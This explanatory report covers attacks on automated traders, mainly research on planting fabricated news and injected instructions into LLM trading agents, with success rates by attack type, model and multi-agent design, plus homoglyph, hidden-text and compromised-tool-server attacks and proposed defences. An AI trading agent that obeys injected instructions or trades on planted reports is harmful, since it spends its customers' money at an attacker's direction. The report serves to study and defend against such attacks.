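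The trial began in October 2025. The alleged victims were three traders, according to DL News' *How the trial of two brothers tests ‘code is law’ tenet*. In November the jury failed to agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial. According to Blockworks, the jurors had to decide who, if anyone, the brothers had defrauded, rather than what had happened.

The defence then asked Clarke to acquit, with support from the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry advocacy group. She did so on 16 November 2026, a year after the mistrial. According to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, she found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that matters to the person who receives it. Wire fraud requires one, and the other charges depended on it. UA.News reports that the ruling closes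 the case without a second trial.

### Fraud by false signals or a trading strategy

Prosecutors described the scheme as a bait-and-switch in which the brothers offered the bots one set of transactions to trade on and then substituted another. They also argued that by running a validator the brothers had posed as an honest one, and that this pretence had led the bots to trade.

Prosecutors also had evidence that the brothers expected trouble. According to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*, they had set up two companies in advance, moved the proceeds through several accounts and searched online for "how to wash crypto". They refused requests to return the money. Such conduct may show a guilty conscience, but the bots could not detect most of it, so it could hardly have deceived them into trading.

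The defence replied that Ethereum has no central authority and relies on economic incentives to govern behaviour. It said the brothers had outsmarted predatory bots and had promised their operators nothing. If the incentives failed to prevent the trade, it argued, the system needed repair, but nobody had committed fraud.

Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, argued against a duty to be an honest validator in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory*. According to the newsletter The Decentralised, the group holds that honesty on a blockchain means obeying the rules built into its software. The argument has a weakness in this case, because the validator broke one of Ethereum's rules and was penalised. The penalty was $1,800, too little to deter someone who stood to gain $25 million. However, breaking a network's rule is different from lying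 to a trader.

Clarke reasoned that a user who posts a purchase in the public queue neither agrees to let a bot sandwich it nor promises that it will enter a block. The bots had inferred from the eight bait transactions that they could make money, but the brothers had never stated this. This part of the ruling matters most for outsiders who set traps, because it covers posting bait, which any user can do.

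**The false commitment.** Clarke held that the false part of the signature could not have influenced the relay, which never checked it. This is easier to dispute, because the relay would presumably not have revealed the block to a validator that sent no commitment at all, so it did rely on receiving something that looked like one. Another problem is that her reasoning seems to give less protection to operators whose systems check less.

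Clarke did not approve of the scheme. She accepted that the brothers had concealed their plans and may have "frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, as Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her. She left open whether they had committed crimes that prosecutors did not charge. Her ruling rests on the wire fraud charge and on the setting, which she called a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg. A court overturned his convictions over a 2022 exploit of the trading platform Mango Markets on similar grounds.

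The bots were acting against the interests of whoever had posted the bait, which helps explain why Clarke did not see the bait as a promise. Their conduct doesn't rule out fraud, though, because the law can protect a person from fraud even while he is exploiting someone else. A regulated market may have stricter rules, such as the US ban on spoofing, which applies even if the trader makes no false statement. The Norwegian day traders were acquitted on different grounds, as their judges did find market manipulation. Clarke's decision does not bind other courts, and a trap that uses spending permissions to steal could raise questions that she did not have to answer.

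### What relays and bots can check

The direct fix for the relay's flaw is for the relay to check the whole commitment, and confirm that the network will accept the block, before revealing the block's contents. This would restore the protection that bots expected, but it would not stop trap tokens, which don't depend on a flaw in the relay.

A bot can check for honeypot tokens by simulating the trade first. *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens* (2026) introduces HONEYCHECK, a program that copies the state of the blockchain at a chosen moment, buys a token in the copy and tries to sell it. It compares the amounts it receives with those the pool's formula predicts. A small shortfall may be a transfer fee, while a shortfall of nearly the whole amount suggests a honeypot. The researchers built the program to study past price-manipulation schemes, but a bot could run the same test before it buys.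 The test shows only how the token behaves at that moment, so a token that becomes a honeypot later can still pass.

Simulating trades beforehand would have helped less in June 2026, because the early trades with JaredFromSubway.eth were profitable and would have passed a check on profit alone. The bot also needed to check which programs were requesting permission to spend its funds, limit each permission to the amount the trade required, and cancel it afterwards. Bitcoinist's *Infamous MEV Bot JaredFromSubway Drained For $7.5 Million* urged operators to simulate trades, verify trading routes and review how their bots grant permissions. These checks take time, which is a disadvantage for a sandwich bot because it competes on speed.

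None of them would have stopped the brothers' substitution in 2023. The bots' purchases came before the changed transactions in the block, so nothing in the pool when they bought could reveal the sale that followed. An operator can still limit the damage by capping what the bot spends on any one token and avoiding tokens that few others trade, but avoiding those tokens means giving up some of the small pools where sandwiching pays best.

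## Fabricated news read by language-model trading agents

Many automated traders react to news, which anyone can invent. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to post a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. They had taken over the account after phishing attempts on AP's corporate network, according to eWeek's *AP News Service Hacked, Fake Tweet Says White House Attacked*. Memmott (2013) reported that the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility.

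The tweet went out to nearly two million followers at 1:07 pm New York time. In the next three minutes, S&P 500 companies lost an estimated $136.5 billion in market value, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and Twitter suspended the account after 15, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). By 1:45 pm the Dow Jones index was well above the previous day's close, so only investors who sold during the plunge lost money, and those who bought from them gained it.

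Daily Maverick reported that some traders blamed automatic trading for both the fall and the rebound. The hackers needed no access to any trading firm's software, but they did need an account that people already trusted. An ordinary account might be enough to mislead newer trading agents, in which a language model reads the news and decides what to buy or sell.

### Brokers that accept AI agents

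The American broker Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on 27 May 2026. Customers connect an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs use outside services. The agent can trade only in a separate account that the customer funds. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. One of the page's sample requests is to study news and social sentiment about a share.

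Interactive Brokers, whose market-making program the Norwegian day traders exploited, is more cautious. In the version it announced in July, the AI drafts an instruction, and the client reviews it and submits the order (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Public.com's guide *Claude Desktop* explains how Anthropic's model Claude can place real orders through a customer's account, and notes that the customer can add a news feed as another tool.

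Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, found that seven of the 14 American brokers she tests run their own connection for agents, all launched in 2026. Their rules differ:

| Service | Does the customer approve each order? | Main limit on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Yes | It can only draft instructions |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | No | It trades only with cash set aside for it, without borrowing or short selling |
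| Robinhood, outside agents | Only if the customer turns approvals on | It trades only in a separate account |
| Webull, hosted connection | Yes | The customer can cap orders and list permitted shares |
| Public, Agentic Brokerage | No, only the strategy | The customer cannot set a cap |

Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes approvals as on by default, but according to Inskip this applies only to Robinhood's own agents. FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* explains that Public's in-house agents act on conditions the customer has defined. A false report would therefore affect Public's agents only if a condition depended on news or if the report first moved the price.

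### False news and injected instructions

In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (October 2026), Wang and Saxena tested what an attacker could do with only a public social-media account. They used an agent of 130 lines of code built around OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agent receives market data, details of its account and a block of news text, and replies with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares and two price limits. The researchers put false items into the news text themselves. They posted nothing online and placed no real orders.

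Wang and Saxena count an attack as a success if the false item changes the action or the number of shares the agent chooses. To rule out random changes, they also ran the agent 150 times with no false item, and its choice never changed.

The whole study covers about 10,000 simulated decisions. In the main test, Wang and Saxena tried 25 fabricated items and 20 injected instructions on 15 US stocks, ten times each.

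| What the attacker added | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79.1% |
| False technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 61.6% |
| One-sided evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague change of mood | 50.7% |
| All fabricated information | 61.7% |
| All injected instructions | 13.8% |

False news fits the agent's task, because the developer told the agent to treat news as evidence and trade on it. An agent that sells after a false report has therefore followed its instructions correctly. An injected instruction, such as an order to disregard the trading rules, conflicts with that task. Written instructions on road signs worked much better than injected instructions did on trading agents, perhaps because an order to proceed looks like part of driving.

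The gap between 62 and 14 per cent depends partly on which instructions the researchers chose. A quarter of the 20 instructions tried to misuse tools that this agent doesn't have, and without those the lower rate rises to 16.2 per cent. All 20 were fixed in advance, so an attacker who kept refining them might do better. The effect also varied widely between stocks. The instructions changed more than half of the decisions about Amazon, but none about Apple.

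### Which reports changed the decision

Two short invented reports of trouble among a company's senior executives changed the agent's decision in every run on all 15 stocks. Wang and Saxena edited several successful items to find out what the agent responded to. When they removed either the source or the signs of urgency from one of the executive reports, its success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero, although the claim was the same. Wording that cast doubt on the claim reduced success by 60 to 80 per cent.

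The researchers conclude that the agent responds to superficial signs of credibility rather than to evidence. But the drop to zero comes from one report about one stock, with five runs of each version. Giving more weight to a claim with a source is also sensible, and the agent's mistake is that it never checks whether the source made the claim.

The trading agent checked which company a report was about. False items that named a different company changed only 7 per cent of decisions, so an attacker has to write a separate post for each target.

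The attack's success also depended on what the agent already planned to do. False technical indicators changed 91 per cent of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12 per cent when it was about to buy. In the second case, the real indicators already supported a purchase, and the false ones did not contradict it. Specific false events changed 69 and 100 per cent of decisions in the two situations.

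When the agent already owned the stock, no attack changed its decision, because it was going to sell anyway. The result is therefore not evidence of resistance. For all five stocks in that test, the agent chose to sell whether it was making or losing money, which is odd for a program meant to follow trends. An agent that kept its shares longer might be vulnerable to false bad news for as long as it held them.

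### Larger models and unmarked items

Wang and Saxena tried five of the strongest attacks on larger OpenAI models, using five stocks.

| Model | Specific false events | False indicators | Seemingly agreeing sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o rejected the false indicators and the sources that seemed to agree. The researchers think it did so by comparing them with the real market data it had been given, but it had no data to check a false event against. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, ignored the reports about executives for the two stocks in which it had no position, but often acted on them for the other three. Some of the changes in GPT-5's answers may be random, because the researchers could not reduce the variation in them as they did with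 GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 was also more than a year old at the time of the study, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

In all the tests described so far, the researchers had placed the false item under a label that marked it as adversarial. A real post would have no such label. For a further test, they put twelve of the strongest items at the top of the news as ordinary headlines, for three stocks:

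| Model | With the label | As an ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude's apparent immunity depended on how the researchers presented the item. They changed both its position and its label, so either change could explain the difference. The result suggests that the main figure of 62 per cent is, if anything, too low for an item that reaches the agent.

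Adding up to 240 other headlines did not weaken the attack, but those headlines were invented remarks about the market in general, and none contradicted the false claim. A more realistic test, which Wang and Saxena leave to future work, would include a denial from the company, such as the one AP issued within minutes in 2013.

### One agent or several

Some developers divide a trading decision among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared three such designs, each ending with the same trader agent. In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader. In a hierarchy, three analysts work separately, and an aggregator combines their reports for the trader. In a peer debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

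| Design | Decisions changed, compared with the single agent's normal choice | Decisions changed, compared with the design's own normal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Hierarchy | 9% | 10% |
| Peer debate | 74% | 84% |

In the hierarchy, the aggregator compared the false claim with the other analysts' findings and passed on a cautious summary, and the trader usually declined to act on it. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to one another until they seemed to agree, so the trader received a false report that appeared to have three supporters.

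The hierarchy's result is promising, but the test was limited. It covered eight stocks, and without false news both the hierarchy and the single agent traded only one of them. It also included no genuine breaking news, so a design that toned down every surprising report would score just as well, even though it would miss the true reports that a news-reading agent is meant to act on.

### What counts as a success

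The success rate counts any change in the agent's decision, so it does not show how often the attacker got the trade he wanted. Of the successes, 95 per cent were changes of action rather than of quantity alone, but these could still go in a direction the attacker did not want. In a separate test of 22 items modelled on real kinds of market news, the agent changed its decision in 543 of 990 runs and did exactly what the attacker wanted in 474, or 48 per cent of all runs. In another 60 runs, false bad news cancelled a planned purchase without causing a sale, which an attacker might also find useful.

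Some changes in the agent's decisions would have no effect at a real broker. The agent had no shares in the main test, so a switch from holding to selling matters only if it can sell borrowed shares (short selling). Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists only buying shares and selling shares already owned, so an agent there couldn't act on a decision to sell shares it didn't own.

Wang and Saxena argue that their simple agent is realistic because a slower, more expensive one would react after the news had lost its value. That argument applies to traders who race to act on news, but less well to Robinhood's other intended customers, such as a long-term investor who wants an agent to rebalance a portfolio.

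The researchers assume that a stranger's post reaches the agent's news text. This first step is the largest one left untested. The tools Robinhood lists cover quotes, positions and orders but not news, so an outside agent has to find news through its own web search or another service. Those services rank and select what they return, and may never show a post from an unknown account. The 62 per cent success rate therefore applies only to posts that reach the agent.

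### What it would take to move a price

Changing one customer's trade is much easier than moving a market. Wang and Saxena's agent had $10,000 of its own money and could borrow as much again, and each false item in favour of a stock led it to buy about $16,000 worth. The total value of the orders that a post causes is roughly

*N* × *a* × *f* × *p* × *q*

where *N* is the number of customers with agents, *a* the share whose agents trade without approval, *f* the share of those whose agents read the post in time and consider that stock, *p* the chance that the agent does what the attacker wants, and *q* the average order. In an invented example, 100,000 customers have agents, 20 per cent of the agents trade unsupervised, and 5 per cent of those read the post. With *p* at 48 per cent and *q* at $16,000, 480 agents place orders worth about $7.7 million. That would hardly affect Apple, but it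 could overwhelm a small company whose shares seldom trade.

For comparison, the investor whose algorithm contributed to the Flash Crash sold more than $4 billion of futures. To match that, about 250,000 agents would each have to place a $16,000 order in the same direction. It is unclear how many customers have connected agents so far. A Robinhood executive told Fortune (2026) in May that the business was still in "a nascent phase" and aimed at early adopters.

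The effect on a small company's share price is hard to predict. Wang and Saxena estimate that one $16,000 order in a thinly traded share costs the agent $5 to $20 more than it expected, or 0.03 to 0.13 per cent. If this percentage grew in proportion to the combined size of the orders, 100 agents placing the same order at once would pay about 3 to 13 per cent extra. If it grew with the square root of the combined size, as it roughly does for large orders in real markets, they would pay only 0.3 to 1.3 per cent extra. Orders that arrive within a few seconds could move the price more than the square-root relationship predicts, because other traders would have little time to respond.

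The researchers worry that many agents will react alike because they use the same few models and read the same sources. The evidence is indirect. They found that false news items could change decisions by models from three companies, but every model received the same trading instructions and the same news. Real customers give their agents different instructions, own different shares and check the news at different times. Nobody has run the attack in a simulated market where many agents trade and the price responds.

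Even if the attacker moved the price, he would profit only if he had traded beforehand, which takes money and leaves a record at a broker. Nor can he be sure of harming the victim, because even if he chooses the direction of the trades, whether they make money depends on how prices move afterward. In a two-month test on past prices of six stocks, repeated false good news left the victim's account $1,309 richer on average, mainly because one of the stocks rose sharply. Repeated false bad news cost it $309.

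### Attacks that need more than a public post

Wang and Saxena describe a different attack, in which Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) replaced letters in headlines with lookalike characters and inserted invisible text, so that a headline looked normal to a person but read differently to a model. One day of altered headlines lowered a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. An outsider can publish his own headlines in this form, but altering a news agency's headlines requires access to its website or to the feed. A program can remove hidden text and convert lookalike letters before the model reads them, but this does not protect against a false sentence written in ordinary letters.

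*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on several parts of a trading agent, using a month of past prices for about 100 large American companies. The more flexible of its agents, which chooses its own tools, earned 7.81 per cent without news, 11.59 per cent with genuine news and 5.26 per cent with false news. With both genuine and false news, this agent at its peak held almost 80 per cent of its money in a single stock, so a few lucky or unlucky purchases could account for much of the difference in a single month. Yan and colleagues also replaced genuine news about the chosen companies with false stories, whereas an outsider can only add false stories alongside the genuine ones.

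Their other attacks need access inside the operator's system. They changed the agent's instructions, added false trades to its stored records, and misreported its cash and holdings after each order. In another attack, a compromised tool server supplied false prices and social-media posts that matched them, so the agent had no genuine market data to check the posts against. A stranger could offer such a server to the public, but he would be inside a customer's system once the customer connected it. An attacker who works through the order book can also change market data, but only by placing orders.

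### Checking the source, waiting and limiting the trade

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter cannot reliably tell a false report from a true one from its text alone, because both can have the same form and the same signs of credibility. A stricter filter blocks more false reports but also more genuine breaking news.

One alternative is to check where a report came from. An agent could act on a claim about a company only if it finds a matching official filing or a statement signed by the company. This would stop an invented report from a stranger, but the agent would also miss true stories that journalists publish first. A signature also doesn't prove that a claim is true, only who published it. In 2013, the false tweet came from AP's real account, so a check on the account alone would have passed it.

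Cross-checking would have worked better that day, because other news organisations did not confirm the explosions and the White House denied them. The sources have to be independent, since three websites that copy one post provide no more evidence than the post itself. The agent must also wait, and by then the price may have moved. Suppose a report is false with probability *p*, acting on a false report costs *L*, and waiting to confirm a true one gives up a gain of *G*. Waiting is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, or

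*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If trading immediately on a true report would earn an agent $50 more than waiting, and trading on a false one would lose it $200, the agent should wait whenever the chance that the report is false exceeds 20 per cent. A long-term investor gains almost nothing by trading immediately, so waiting is almost always right. A trader who relies on being first gives up most of that advantage by waiting.

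Having the customer approve each order adds a similar delay. It also gives him a chance to look for a second source, though he may simply approve what the agent proposes.

A position limit does not delay trades. If the agent can trade at most 10 per cent of a $20,000 account on an unconfirmed report, it trades $2,000 instead of $16,000, and a false report does an eighth of the damage. The gain from a true report shrinks by the same proportion. The limit has to cover all trades based on unconfirmed news, or an attacker could get past it with several posts. Webull's locally installed connection limits each order to $10,000, according to Inskip, but that would not stop an agent from placing two orders.

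Wang and Saxena combine these ideas in a sample defence that scores how strongly market data and other sources support a report, then limits the trade according to the score. They have not measured how well it works. An agent built this way could make a small trade at once and a larger one after confirmation, which would keep some of the advantage of acting quickly.
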